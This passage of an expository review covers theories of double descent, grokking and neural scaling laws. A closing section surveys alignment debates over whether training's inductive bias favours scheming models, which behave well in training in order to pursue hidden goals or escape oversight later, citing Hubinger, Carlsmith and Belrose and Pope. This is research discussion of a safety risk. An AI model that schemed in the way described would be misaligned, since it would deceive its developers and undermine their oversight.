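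They also trained both layers of an ordinary network on 4,000 digits. Each digit has ten outputs to fit, so they expected the peak near 40,000 parameters, or about 50 hidden neurons, and found it there. Random forests, which average many decision trees, had a similar curve. Loog and colleagues acknowledge that these results go well beyond what the physicists had covered.

In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) found the effect in modern networks, including translation models and image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with some wrong labels. They also found that more data can make a model worse, as the least-squares formula implies. In that formula, with 200 features, going from 100 examples to 190 raises the noise term from about 1 to 190/9 ≈ 21, because it moves the model towards the peak in test error.

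### More than one peak

In 2020 theorists predicted further peaks. Ben Adlam and Jeffrey Pennington analysed kernel regression with the NTK of a finite network and found that another peak can appear when the number of parameters scales with the square of the number of examples. Stéphane d'Ascoli, Levent Sagun and Giulio Biroli studied a network with d inputs and p hidden neurons whose first layer stays random. As the number of examples n grows, the network's error can peak at n = d and again at n = p.

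The extra peak comes from the part of each hidden response φ(w·x) that is linear in x. Across all the neurons, these linear parts contain only d independent features, so fitting them becomes unstable near n = d. The nonlinear remainder acts like a ridge penalty and lowers the peak, so the peak should be tall only if the labels are noisy and φ is nearly linear. D'Ascoli and his coauthors trained ordinary networks on noisy regression tasks and found both peaks.

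This is a strong advance prediction because the positions of the peaks involve no fitted constants and an account based on parameter count alone predicts only one peak. It was less surprising because Loog and others had already reported learning curves with several descents in other models.

### Why did the early theory change nothing?

The physicists treated the peak as overfitting, for which they had remedies, and did not conclude that engineers should build larger networks. Krogh and Hertz had solved a linear model that improves on the far side of the peak, where there are fewer examples than weights. But they argued in 1991 that good generalization "should not be expected" from a nonlinear network in that regime, and added that this agreed with the folklore of the time.

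Common practices also made the effect hard to see. Belkin and colleagues point out that statisticians usually worked with a small, fixed set of features or used regularization, which flattens the peak. People who used random features did so to save computation, so they used far fewer features than examples. In neural networks the peak is narrow, and early stopping masks it. By the time the effect was rediscovered, engineers were already building very large networks because these worked better, so the theory came too late to change their decisions.

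The effect seems to matter little for current training. Jeffares and van der Schaar note that it generally does not appear in studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with size, and suggest regularization as the reason. The amount of data probably matters too. The 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 trained on about 45 tokens per parameter, so it was far from being able to fit every token exactly. Developers who train large models for many passes over a small dataset have more reason to watch for a peak, but they can use the remedies from the 1990s.

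The theory was a strong success for linear models. Vallet's experiment came first, so the peak is use-novel, meaning it was already known but not used to build the theory. The theory also implies that at the peak even useless extra features should help, which Marina Skurichina and Robert Duin confirmed in 1998. Nobody predicted the peak for deep networks, and the theorists who came closest expected the opposite. For those networks, the theory made at best a weak advance prediction, by analogy with a linear model.

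### Grokking as a late move from lazy to rich training

In 2022, Alethea Power and others trained small transformers on tables of modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. One network fitted its training examples within 1,000 steps but took nearly a million steps to correctly answer examples it hadn't seen.

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* that grokking networks start in the lazy regime, with features that do not suit the task. The features keep changing slowly after the network has fitted the training data, and the error on new data falls once they suit the task.

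Kumar and colleagues' main example is a two-layer network that learns the square of one hidden direction in a D-dimensional input. A kernel needs on the order of D² examples to learn this function, while a network that learns features needs on the order of D. Grokking should therefore occur between roughly 100 and 10,000 examples if D = 100. With fewer, the network never generalizes, and with many more, training and test error fall together. They tracked the test error in such a network and split it into parts. At first the network wrongly fitted a linear function, which its initial kernel favours, and the test error rose. Later the weights turned towards the hidden direction and the error fell.

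On this account, anything that makes training lazier should lengthen the delay, and anything that makes it richer should shorten it. The experiments agreed:

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Smaller output multiplier α, handwritten digits | The delay vanishes, although the initial weights are as large as before |
| Smaller α, one-layer transformer on modular addition | The delay vanishes at α = 0.15 |
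| No weight decay, two-layer network on modular addition | Grokking still occurs, and the weights grow |
| Labels taken from the 1st, 70th or 100th eigenvector of the initial NTK | The network generalizes at once, late or never |

Earlier explanations attributed grokking to weight decay gradually shrinking the weights. The third result contradicts this as a general explanation. Kumar and colleagues argue that large initial weights cause grokking only because they make training lazy. *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena* (2025) lists other ways to remove the delay, such as scaling up the targets, and describes grokking as a special case of poor initialization. However, *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) calls the causal role of weight size unclear.

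Weight decay can determine how long grokking is delayed, even if grokking does not require it. Kaifeng Lyu and others proved in 2023 that some networks with large initial weights and slight weight decay first reach the kernel solution and later leave it abruptly. To see what determines the timing, suppose the weights start at α times their normal size.

1. The network soon fits the training data, so the gradient of the loss almost vanishes.
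2. Weight decay of strength λ then shrinks the weights as αe^(−λt).
3. They return to normal size, and training becomes rich, at about t = ln(α)/λ.

With α = 100 and λ = 0.001, the transition comes after about 4,600 units of training time, and halving λ doubles that time. Without weight decay, the transition usually comes much later and is less sharp, according to *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025).

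### Grokking as a phase transition

Noa Rubin, Inbar Seroussi and Zohar Ringel applied statistical mechanics more directly in 2023. They compared grokking to a first-order phase transition, such as water freezing, in which a system jumps from one state to another. The order parameter is the overlap between a hidden neuron's weights and the teacher's features. Before the transition, the overlaps are spread around zero, as in a lazy network. After it, some neurons line up with the teacher while others do not, much as ice and water can coexist.

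They derived this for a cubic polynomial and for modular addition. The analogy with freezing suggests a reason for the delay, since water can stay liquid below its freezing point until a crystal forms. But their theory describes the states that networks settle into after long, noisy training, so it does not predict how long the delay lasts. Kumar and colleagues' account follows training over time, but it does not give a precise delay or sample size either. In both accounts, networks learn useful features late, but the accounts differ on whether this happens gradually or in a jump. A sudden jump in accuracy is not enough to show which is right, because accuracy can jump while the loss falls smoothly.

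### Could theorists have predicted it?

A simple form of delayed generalization was implicit in the linear model that Krogh and Hertz solved in 1990. They found that with exactly one example per weight, the test error falls only as 1/√t, where t is the training time. In their model the training error is proportional to the rate at which the test error falls, so the training error falls as 1/t^(3/2). Training 100 times longer therefore divides the training error by 1,000 but the test error by only 10. The difference again comes from the badly sampled directions, which hardly affect the training error but contribute fully to the test error.

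Noam Levi and others showed in 2023 that linear models of this kind can produce curves that look like grokking if an output counts as accurate when it is within a fixed distance of the right answer. A linear model has no rich regime, so a move from lazy to rich training cannot be the only cause of delayed generalization. That move is still the best-supported explanation for the networks in which Kumar and colleagues removed the delay by changing α.

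The lazy-to-rich theory explained why grokking exists only after it had been observed, although the theory of the two regimes was four years old when Power and others published their results. It did predict in advance the effects of changing α and the labels. These are strong predictions because the theory of shrinking weights gives no reason to expect them, but they concern only the direction of each effect. The phase-transition account also explained the delay only after it had been observed. Engineers have had little practical use for either account. Jeffares and van der Schaar report that attempts to find grokking in realistic settings have failed, and that outside small algorithmic tasks researchers have had to enlarge the initial weights to produce it. That is consistent with the lazy-to-rich account, because engineers already choose initial weights that let networks learn features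 early.

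## Can the theory predict scaling laws?

Developers of large models can mostly ignore double descent and grokking, but they plan their training runs around scaling laws. A scaling law is an equation in which a network's loss on new data falls as a power of its size, of the amount of training data or of the computation spent on training. For a model with N parameters, it has the form

L(N) = E + A/N^α

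For language models, L is usually the cross-entropy, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. E is the irreducible loss, which remains however large the model is, because nobody can predict the next token with certainty. The exponent α sets how quickly the rest of the loss shrinks.

Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, refitted the published losses of Chinchilla, a family of language models from DeepMind, and found E = 1.82, A = 478 and α = 0.35. With unlimited data, this fit predicts a loss of 2.17 for a model with 1 billion parameters and 1.98 for one with 10 billion. The tenfold increase removes 55% of the reducible loss (the part above E), but only 9% of the total.

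OpenAI's best-known scaling law, from 2020, leaves out E and has an exponent of 0.076, so ten times as many parameters lower the total loss by 16%. The missing E probably accounts for much of the difference between the two exponents. Barkeshli and his coauthors found that leaving it out can shrink an exponent by more than half. Theorists have tried to predict both kinds of exponent, which makes some of their successes hard to compare.

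### Learning curves before 2020

Physicists derived power-law learning curves in the early 1990s. In 1992 Sebastian Seung, Haim Sompolinsky and Naftali Tishby used statistical mechanics to show that the error of networks with smooth nonlinearities eventually falls as an inverse power of the number of examples. A year later, Corinna Cortes and others proposed predicting a classifier's performance on a large training set by fitting a curve to its results on small ones, as developers now do with scaling laws.

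The exponents in these theories were usually 1 or 1/2. An exponent of 1 arises when the squared error in each weight, estimated from D examples, is proportional to 1/D. In 2017 Joel Hestness and others at Baidu measured learning curves for translation, language modelling, speech recognition and image classification, and found power laws, but with exponents between about 0.07 and 0.35. Ten times more data removes 90% of the reducible error if the exponent is 1, but only 15% if it is 0.07.

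In January 2020, Jared Kaplan and others at OpenAI reported that a language model's loss falls as a power law in model size, data and computation. Most theories of the exponents came later, although theorists already had results for kernels.

### Why is the exponent so small?

*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of scaling. When the dataset is fixed and the network gets wider, the network approaches an infinite-width limit. The random fluctuations around that limit have a variance of order 1/n, where n is the width, and the loss approaches its limiting value at the same rate, so the exponent is 1 whatever the data look like. Bahri and colleagues call this variance-limited scaling. In resolution-limited scaling, the resource that grows is the one limiting the network's performance, and the exponent depends on the problem.

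Both kinds of exponent occur in the same network. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) solves linear and random-feature models and finds that the bottleneck resource always has the nontrivial exponent, while the other resources have an exponent of 1. The existence of an infinite-width limit is therefore enough to give the exponent for a resource that is not in short supply, but developers need the exponent for the bottleneck.

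One explanation of the small exponents is geometric. Realistic photographs lie on a curved surface, the data manifold, which has far fewer dimensions than the space of all possible pixel values. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, derived α ≈ 4/d for a manifold with d dimensions. In outline, a network with N parameters can divide the manifold into about N cells, each of width N^(−1/d). If the network fits a linear function in each cell, its error is proportional to the square of the width. The loss is the square of that error, so it scales as N^(−4/d).

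Sharma and Kaplan tested the formula on random teacher networks, where they could vary d, and on image classifiers and GPT-type language models. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a review of open problems in AI safety, reports that the estimated dimension of some small datasets predicted the exponent for model size. It is less clear what the formula should match for language. An exponent of 0.076 implies about 53 dimensions, while Barkeshli and colleagues' 0.35 implies about 11. They also point out that sequences of discrete tokens have no obvious manifold.

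### Exponents from kernel spectra

Kernel regression theory predicts scaling exponents directly. With P examples, a kernel learns roughly the P modes with the largest eigenvalues, and the error is the signal power in the remaining modes. If the power in mode k falls as k^(−1.5), the power beyond mode P is about 2/√P, so the error falls with an exponent of 0.5. If the power falls as k^(−1.1), the exponent is 0.1. *Asymptotic learning curves of kernel methods* (2019) measured exponents of about 0.4 on MNIST and 0.1 on CIFAR-10, and used a teacher-student model to explain why the exponents are so far from 1.

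Blake Bordelon and others derived kernel learning curves from the kernel's spectrum in 2020 and later described how the curves change during training. In 2024 Elliot Paquette and others solved a random-feature model trained by stochastic gradient descent with new examples at every step. They found four main phases, with different formulas for the best model size at a given amount of computation. The phase depends on how quickly the data's spectrum and the target's weights fall off.

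These calculations are exact enough to test, but they assume fixed features. Vyas and colleagues had already shown that real networks can have much steeper learning curves than their tangent kernels. Even with fixed features, the power law can depend on the optimizer as well as the spectrum. In *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, Ramani and Jain (2026) trained random-feature models with five variants of the optimizer on six spectra. Optimizers that rescale the gradient to account for curvature consistently gave steeper power laws. They leave open whether the same is true of large language models.

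### Skills learned one at a time

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) assumes that a network learns separate pieces of knowledge or skill, called quanta, starting with those it needs most often. It also assumes that the kth skill is needed with a frequency proportional to k^(−(α+1)).

1. A network that has learned the first K skills still makes errors on the rest, whose total frequency is proportional to K^(−α).
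2. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, K is proportional to N, and the exponent for model size is α.
3. If a network needs a fixed number of examples of each skill, then K grows as D^(1/(α+1)), and the exponent for data is α/(α+1).

They built an artificial task to match these assumptions, with 500 small puzzles whose frequencies followed a power law with α = 0.4. The losses fell roughly as predicted, though the results for model size were noisy.

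For language, "The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" measured a scaling exponent of 0.083 across six Pythia models. Under the theory, this implies that the frequency of the kth most common skill falls as k^(−1.083). To check this, the paper clustered 10,000 tokens by the gradients they produced in the smallest model, assuming that tokens with similar gradients rely on the same skill. The size of the kth largest cluster fell as about k^(−1.24), which is consistent with the theory because the method has an uncertainty of at least 0.2. But with that much uncertainty, the cluster sizes predict a scaling exponent anywhere between 0.04 and 0.44, so the comparison hardly tests the theory.

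The relation between the two exponents is easier to check. If the exponent for model size is 0.35, the quanta model predicts a data exponent of 0.35/1.35, or about 0.26. Barkeshli and colleagues' fit to the Chinchilla losses gives 0.37. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) also reports that the quanta model usually underestimates the exponent for training steps. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) treats quanta and manifolds as two limits of a single model, in which networks learn many skills gradually and in parallel.

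### Too many features for the width

A language model with a width of a few thousand has to represent more than 50,000 tokens. It cannot give each token its own perpendicular direction, so the token vectors overlap, which researchers call superposition. In a model of width n, two random unit vectors have an average squared overlap of 1/n. If this overlap causes most of the loss, the loss should fall in proportion to 1/n.

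In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) studied a small model that compresses and reconstructs a long list of features. When they made it represent only the most common features, the scaling exponent depended on how often each feature occurred, as in the quanta model. When it represented all the features with overlaps, the exponent stayed near 1 for a wide range of frequencies.

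They then examined four families of language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The squared overlaps between token vectors fell roughly as 1/n, where n is the model's width, and the loss fell as a power of n with a fitted exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. Chinchilla's known exponent of 0.35 is for loss against parameter count N. Because N grows as about n^2.52, this corresponds to an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06 for loss against width.

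This is close to the predicted value of 1, given that the theory has no fitted exponent. However, variance-limited scaling also gives 1/n, so the measured overlaps are better evidence for superposition than the exponent is. Liu and colleagues did not solve their small model exactly, and their account does not cover how loss depends on data.

### Computing an exponent from text

Simon and colleagues say the decisive test of any theory of scaling laws is computing the exponents from first principles, and that no framework can yet do this robustly in realistic settings. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It considers models that are large enough and trained for long enough that only the amount of text limits their performance.

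1. Words that stand near each other in a text are correlated. The strength of the correlation between tokens t positions apart falls as t^(−β).
2. In a sample of D tokens, chance alone produces apparent correlations of about 1/√D. A model can learn to use a distant token only if its correlation stands out from this noise, so the useful context extends back about D^(1/(2β)) tokens.
3. The next token is easier to predict with more context. With t tokens of context, the remaining uncertainty exceeds its final value by an amount proportional to t^(−γ).
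4. Putting the useful context from step 2 into step 3 gives a reducible loss proportional to D^(−γ/(2β)).

The exponent is therefore γ/(2β), where γ and β are properties of the text. Cagnetta and colleagues measured both for TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and for WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

| Text | γ | β | Predicted exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
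| TinyStories | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
| WikiText | 0.265 ± 0.016 | 0.94 ± 0.16 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

On TinyStories, ten times more text should lengthen the useful context 3.7-fold and reduce the reducible loss by 35%.

They trained GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style models from scratch on samples of different sizes. The measured exponent depends somewhat on which points go into the fit, so they compared ranges instead of single numbers. When they fitted up to 10 of the first 12 points on TinyStories, or all 8 on WikiText, the 95% confidence intervals overlapped the prediction.

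A second test compared the curves of loss against amount of data for each context length t. If the theory is right, multiplying the loss by t^γ and dividing the amount of data by t^(2β) should make the curves line up. They lined up, and in most cases the match got visibly worse with values of β or γ outside the measured ranges. The exception was the LLaMA-style model on TinyStories, whose curves matched best with a β of 0.6 to 0.7.

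The theory assumes that a model quickly learns to use whatever context is within reach. Cagnetta and colleagues checked this for contexts of up to 12 tokens and found that the remaining error fell faster than the overall loss. They expect the assumption to fail for kernels and shallow networks, so the theory is not an application of the lazy limit.

The researchers needed trained networks to estimate γ because there are too many possible contexts to count. This is less circular than it sounds, because they read γ from how the loss varies with context length at the largest amount of data, not from how it varies with the amount of data. A method based on counting matching passages also gave a consistent curve. On WikiText, correlations follow one power law up to about 32 tokens and another beyond that. The researchers used the first because the useful context in their experiments was only a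 few tens of tokens long. Commercial models train on trillions of tokens with contexts of 100,000 tokens or more, and nobody has tested the formula at that scale.

### Do the exponents depend on the data at all?

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that current language models all have the same exponents, and that data and architecture change only the constants in front. Their formula is

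L = a/τ^(1/3) + b/n + c/ℓ + E

where ℓ is the number of layers and τ is the sum of the learning rates over all training steps. The width term comes from superposition, and the depth term from layers that do similar jobs and average out one another's errors. The time term, from *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (2026), comes from softmax. A simple calculation shows how an exponent of 1/3 can arise. Suppose the loss falls as 1/w, where w is the size of the scores that softmax turns into probabilities. The slope is then 1/w², so gradient descent increases w at a rate of 1/w². This makes w grow as τ^(1/3), and the loss falls as τ^(−1/3).

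Fits to four Pythia models with the time exponent left free gave values between 0.31 and 0.37. In training that never repeats data, the time τ is roughly proportional to the amount of data D, so the data exponent should also be about 1/3. The original Chinchilla paper reported a data exponent of 0.28, and a later replication reported 0.37. The number of parameters grows as n²ℓ, where n is width and ℓ is depth, so if width and depth grow in proportion, the exponent for model size is also 1/3.

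One theory predicts a data-scaling exponent of 0.14 to 0.19, and the other predicts 0.33. Liu and Gore suggest that both are right at different stages of training. The smaller exponents match early training, when the model's predictions are still spread over many tokens, and the larger one applies once they are sharply peaked. The theories also differ on whether the exponent depends on the text. Cagnetta and colleagues predict that it does, but their two predictions differ by only 0.044, with a combined uncertainty of about 0.028. More varied corpora would provide a much better test.

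Barkeshli and colleagues varied the data much more widely. They trained two-layer transformers on random walks over a network of about 8,000 points, on text generated from the frequencies of neighbouring token pairs, on text written by tiny transformers, and on real web pages. The table gives the average exponents.

| Training data | Scaling rules | Exponent for model size | Exponent for data |
|---|---|---|---|
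| Random walks | μP | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Token-pair text | μP | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text from a one-layer transformer | μP | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text from a two-layer transformer | μP | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Web pages | μP | About 0.5 | About 0.5 |
| Web pages | Standard | 0.35 | 0.51 |

The random walks contain no power laws, but the loss still followed a power law far more closely than an exponential curve. Scaling laws therefore don't require power laws in the data, although the kernel and quanta accounts might suggest that they do. The exponent for model size falls by half as the data become more like language. This is hard to reconcile with Liu and Gore's claim that exponents are fixed, but their claim concerns large models, and the models here had two layers.

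The last two rows suggest that μP makes extra parameters more valuable, but the two experiments also differed in context length and batch size. Barkeshli and colleagues, who did not compare optimizers, call the evidence preliminary.

Other evidence on architecture and optimizers is mixed. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) cites two studies of architecture. In one, building rotational symmetry into models that predict the forces between atoms changed the exponents on the same data. In the other, the data exponent for translation models barely changed with the architecture. *Same Architecture, Different Capacity* (2026) cites work on language models that treats AdamW, Muon and three other optimizers as having the same exponents and differing only by a constant factor. A theory based on text statistics alone could be adequate for language models and still fail elsewhere.

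### Who decided how to spend the compute?

Training a language model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so with a fixed amount of computation, a developer has to choose between a larger model and more data. Kaplan and others concluded in 2020 that N should grow as the 0.73 power of computation and D as the 0.27 power. With a hundred times as much computation, a developer would make the model 29 times as large but use only 3.5 times as much data. GPT-3, from the same year, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

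In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and others at DeepMind repeated the analysis and found that model size and training data should grow about equally, by a factor of ten each in this example. They trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. It outperformed a model four times its size that had used the same amount of computation, and developers changed their plans as a result.

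Both recommendations came from fitted curves. Hoffmann and others fitted

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Under this formula, the best N grows as the β/(α+β) power of the budget. The refitted exponents of 0.35 and 0.37 are nearly equal, so model size and the amount of data should grow at almost the same rate. Neither the exponents nor the formula came from theory. Barkeshli and colleagues found that a small neural network fitted to the same losses had almost half the formula's validation error, and they recommend dropping the formula.

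Theory did not settle the disagreement between OpenAI and DeepMind either. Other researchers traced much of it to whether the parameter count N includes the embeddings, and Barkeshli and colleagues reproduced the effect with two-layer transformers. When they left the embeddings out, the best model size grew with compute with an exponent of 0.74, close to OpenAI's. When they counted them, the best model size and the amount of data grew at nearly the same rate.

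Liu and Gore's fixed exponents imply that N and D should grow in proportion, but they published this four years after Chinchilla. The number of tokens per parameter still depends on the cube of a ratio of fitted constants, so a 10% error in that ratio changes the answer by about a third. They also derive an optimal width-to-depth ratio of about 64 for Chinchilla models, but any value from 20 to 180 adds less than 5% to the reducible loss, so developers had little to gain from knowing the optimum.

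Simon and colleagues count scaling laws among the ways theory already helps engineers, which is true only if theory includes regularities found by measurement. Infinite-width theory's clearest contribution to scaling laws is indirect. A fitted curve is misleading if the larger models were trained with badly chosen learning rates, and that theory's μP makes this less likely.

### The grade

In the 1990s, statistical mechanics predicted that error would fall as a power of the amount of data, but the exponents it usually gave were wrong for deep networks. Kernel theory gives the correct exponents for kernels but not for networks that learn features. The manifold and quanta accounts made correct predictions on artificial tasks. On language, the quanta account is close to a postdiction, because its expected cluster sizes were derived from the exponent it was meant to explain. Its prediction for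 data scaling is also too low. The superposition account predicts how loss depends on width and was not built using that relationship, but this is only weak evidence for the account, because a rival predicts the same exponent.

Liu and Gore derive a data exponent of 1/3 from the behaviour of softmax, but the Chinchilla measurements close to it were already published. Their result is therefore at best use-novel, meaning that it matches known measurements that weren't used to derive it. Cagnetta and colleagues' formula is the only one here that computes a data exponent from the measured statistics of a particular text. None of its constants are fitted to the learning curve it predicts, so it is a strong advance prediction for small collections of text, even though the calculation and the measurements appeared together. For the models that developers build, nobody computed an exponent before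 someone had measured it, and only fitted curves changed how developers divide their compute between model size and training data.

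## How have alignment researchers used the theory to argue about what networks learn?

Many functions fit the same training data, and they can behave very differently on other inputs. *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation*, which came out of a 2022 training programme for alignment researchers, gives the example of a game-playing agent trained to collect a coin. During training the coin is always at the end of the level, so "go to the coin" and "go to the end" earn the same reward. Which of the two the agent learns therefore depends on inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and a training method to produce some functions more often than others.

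The same ambiguity leads to a worry about deception. A scheming model behaves well in training only because doing so helps it pursue some other goal later. It earns the same reward as an aligned model, so inductive bias may determine which one developers get. Researchers have argued about this mostly on the online forums LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and several have used infinite-width theory to describe the bias.

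### Is training like drawing a network at random?

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared two ways of getting a network that fits a training set S. One is to train it with stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The other is to keep drawing random weights until a network happens to fit. Random drawing produces a function f that fits the data with probability

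P(f | S) = P(f)/P(S)

where P(f) is the chance that random weights compute f, and P(S) is the chance that they fit the data at all. If one function has P(f) = 10⁻²⁰ and another has 10⁻²³, random drawing produces the more common one a thousand times as often.

For each experiment, Mingard and colleagues trained between 10,000 and a million networks on two-class tasks, such as sorting images or film reviews. They counted two networks as the same function if both gave the same labels to a test set. Sampling random networks until one fit the training data was infeasible, so they estimated P(f | S) from the Gaussian process that describes infinitely wide random networks.

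The two probabilities agreed closely for several architectures and optimizers. P(f | S) varied by hundreds of orders of magnitude and was largest for simple functions with few test errors. Mingard and colleagues concluded that networks generalize mainly because of their architecture, and that the choice of optimizer has a smaller effect. If they are right, alignment researchers could judge whether training tends to produce schemers by estimating what share of weight space schemers occupy, and could ignore the details of training.

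However, the experiments deliberately used wide networks to keep the Gaussian-process estimate accurate, so they are most informative about networks near the lazy limit. Mingard (2025), in *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, describes SGD as approximating Bayesian inference in wide networks and studies how the approximation breaks down when networks learn features. Göring, Mingard and colleagues (2025), in *A simple mean field model of feature learning*, have since worked on a theory of the Bayesian posterior that includes feature learning.

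### The objection from feature learning

*NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features*, a forum post, made the objection before most of this work appeared.

1. Engineers often train a network on one task and then fine-tune it on another with little data. This works because the hidden neurons have learned features that both tasks need.
2. In the NTK and Gaussian-process limits, hidden neurons compute the same functions after training as before.
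3. These limits therefore leave out something important about real networks.

The post also expressed doubt that Mingard and colleagues' result would hold on harder tasks, because conditioning an infinitely wide random network on the data amounts to Gaussian-process regression.

One commenter replied that useful features might be combinations of many neurons, which can change even if each neuron barely moves. The post's author agreed that some combinations change and weakened the claim to say that a kernel transfers knowledge only if a feature relates to the answer in the same way in both tasks. If pictures of eyes count towards "yes" in the old task and "no" in the new one, the earlier training hurts performance on the new task. The author then cited a study in which replacing trained networks with their empirical NTKs reduced accuracy by 0.5% on handwritten digits, 13% on CIFAR and 18%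 on part of ImageNet. The commenter moved towards the author's view.

A second exchange concerned simplicity. A commenter suggested that infinitely wide networks do favour simple functions, because of how much weight space those functions occupy. The author separated two claims:

- every function that occupies a large volume of weight space is simple;
- every simple function occupies a large volume.

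The proofs cited in support of Mingard and colleagues establish only the first claim, but a true simplicity prior needs both. If "simple" means having a short program, parity is a counterexample to the second claim, because it has a very short program but is hard for networks to learn. In the discussion of *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks*, a reply that appears to be Mingard's agrees that program length is not the best measure of simplicity. Arguments about deception often assume that training favours whatever is simplest to describe, but a goal that takes few words to state may be hard for a network to represent.

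### Reading the prior off a kernel

*Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation* tried to use the theory directly. If a network behaves like its kernel, the log-probability of a set of labels Y before training is, apart from a constant,

−½ × [(v₁·Y)²/λ₁ + (v₂·Y)²/λ₂ + …]

where vᵢ and λᵢ are the kernel's eigenvectors and eigenvalues. To forecast a network's answers on new inputs, one fixes the training labels, tries different labels for the new inputs, and picks the most probable. For example, a pattern of length 1 scores −0.5 along an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1, and −5 along one with eigenvalue 0.1. The kernel therefore favours the former by a factor of e^4.5, or about 90.

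When the researchers behind the post tried this on a small ReLU network trained on five points, some predictions failed badly. At one input, the kernel predicted a value near 3, but the trained network had no such spike. The researchers suspected a mistake in their code or their understanding, so the failures are weak evidence against the theory. They also acknowledged that the method reveals little about alignment, because nobody knows how to express "this network is deceptive" in terms of eigenvectors.

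One author defended the general approach against the objection from feature learning, arguing that a theory that gave the right probability to every function would predict how networks generalize, even if it did not describe hidden neurons. That is correct in principle, but the NTK does not give the right probabilities. Vyas and colleagues found that real networks' errors fall faster with more data than those of their kernels.

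### Wide networks as ensembles

Another argument from the forums is about how an infinitely wide network would use a sophisticated circuit that happened to exist at initialization. In the hypothetical setup, training adjusts only the last layer, which combines a huge number of random features. A tiny fraction p of these features already give the correct label, +1 or −1, on all d training examples. The rest give +1 or −1 at random with equal probability.

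1. Gradient descent gives each feature a weight proportional to its overlap with the labels, so its contribution to the output is proportional to the overlap squared.
2. A perfect feature has an overlap of d, and so contributes in proportion to d². A random feature's overlap is typically about √d, so it contributes in proportion to d.
3. The perfect features dominate only if pd² is greater than d, which means that d must exceed 1/p.

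If a circuit is as rare as 40 heads in a row, its probability p is 2⁻⁴⁰, and the network needs about a trillion examples before it relies mainly on that circuit. A learner that could pick out a single hypothesis would need only around 40 examples, since each one rules out half of the remaining hypotheses that guess at random. The wide network instead acts like an ensemble, averaging many features that are each slightly better than chance.

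The calculation assumes frozen features. Under that assumption, any circuit complicated enough to plan a deception would be rare and would get almost no weight, which would be reassuring about scheming if it described language models. But networks in the rich regime can build circuits during training rather than relying on ones that occur by chance, so the same reassurance does not apply to them.

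### Arguments about deception

In two December 2019 posts about double descent, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger argued that the second fall in error is evidence that inductive bias still matters in very large models. Past the peak in error, a model can fit its training data in many ways, and training finds better solutions as the model gets larger, so something other than the data must be selecting among them. If so, it would be a mistake to expect scale alone to remove the ambiguity between an aligned model and one that only appears aligned.

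The exact theory of double descent covers linear models, and language models usually train on too much data to reach the second fall in error. Hubinger's conclusion still holds without double descent. The coin example shows that data can leave a goal undetermined whatever the model's size, and random-label experiments by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues show that capacity alone cannot explain generalization, though neither result establishes whether inductive bias favours schemers.

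In a long report of 2023, *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined an argument that does point in a direction.

1. A model with almost any long-term goal has a reason to behave well during training, since this protects the goal and may bring it power later.
2. Far more possible goals are of this kind than are goals that developers would want.
3. Unless we know that training favours the wanted goals, we should give substantial weight to the others.

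Carlsmith estimated a roughly 25% chance of scheming in advanced, goal-directed models trained by standard methods. He treated the counting argument as a loose reason for concern rather than a calculation, and weighed it against opposing considerations, such as the extra reasoning a schemer has to do.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope criticized this kind of reasoning in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), pointing out that a similar argument would "prove" that neural networks cannot generalize. There are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to label 100 test images as cats or dogs, and only about one in 65 quadrillion of these labellings gets at least 90 right. Judging by this count, a network that fits its training data should do no better than chance on new images. Networks do much better, so counting functions is a bad guide to what training produces.

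Hubinger replied that they had counted the wrong thing. If one counts programs or weight settings instead of functions, simple functions come up far more often, and the same method predicts that networks generalize. Mingard and colleagues' experiments support him. But Carlsmith's argument counts goals, and nobody knows how much of weight space each goal occupies. A scheming goal might occupy a millionth of the volume of an honest goal, or less, which could outweigh any advantage scheming goals have in number.

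Infinite-width theory gives a way to calculate such volumes, but only for functions defined by their labels on a modest set of inputs. The calculation is most accurate in the limit where networks learn no features. A schemer would differ from an aligned model mainly on rare inputs, such as a real opportunity to escape oversight. No one has built a test set from such inputs and estimated the probabilities.

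### The mean-field alternative

A Bayesian theory does not have to use the lazy limit. Vaintrob and Hänni (2026), in *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks*, asked what an infinitely wide network can learn under the mean-field scaling, where features change. They measure the difficulty of a target by its reduced entropy,

s = −(1/N) × ln(probability that a random network of width N has an error of at most ε)

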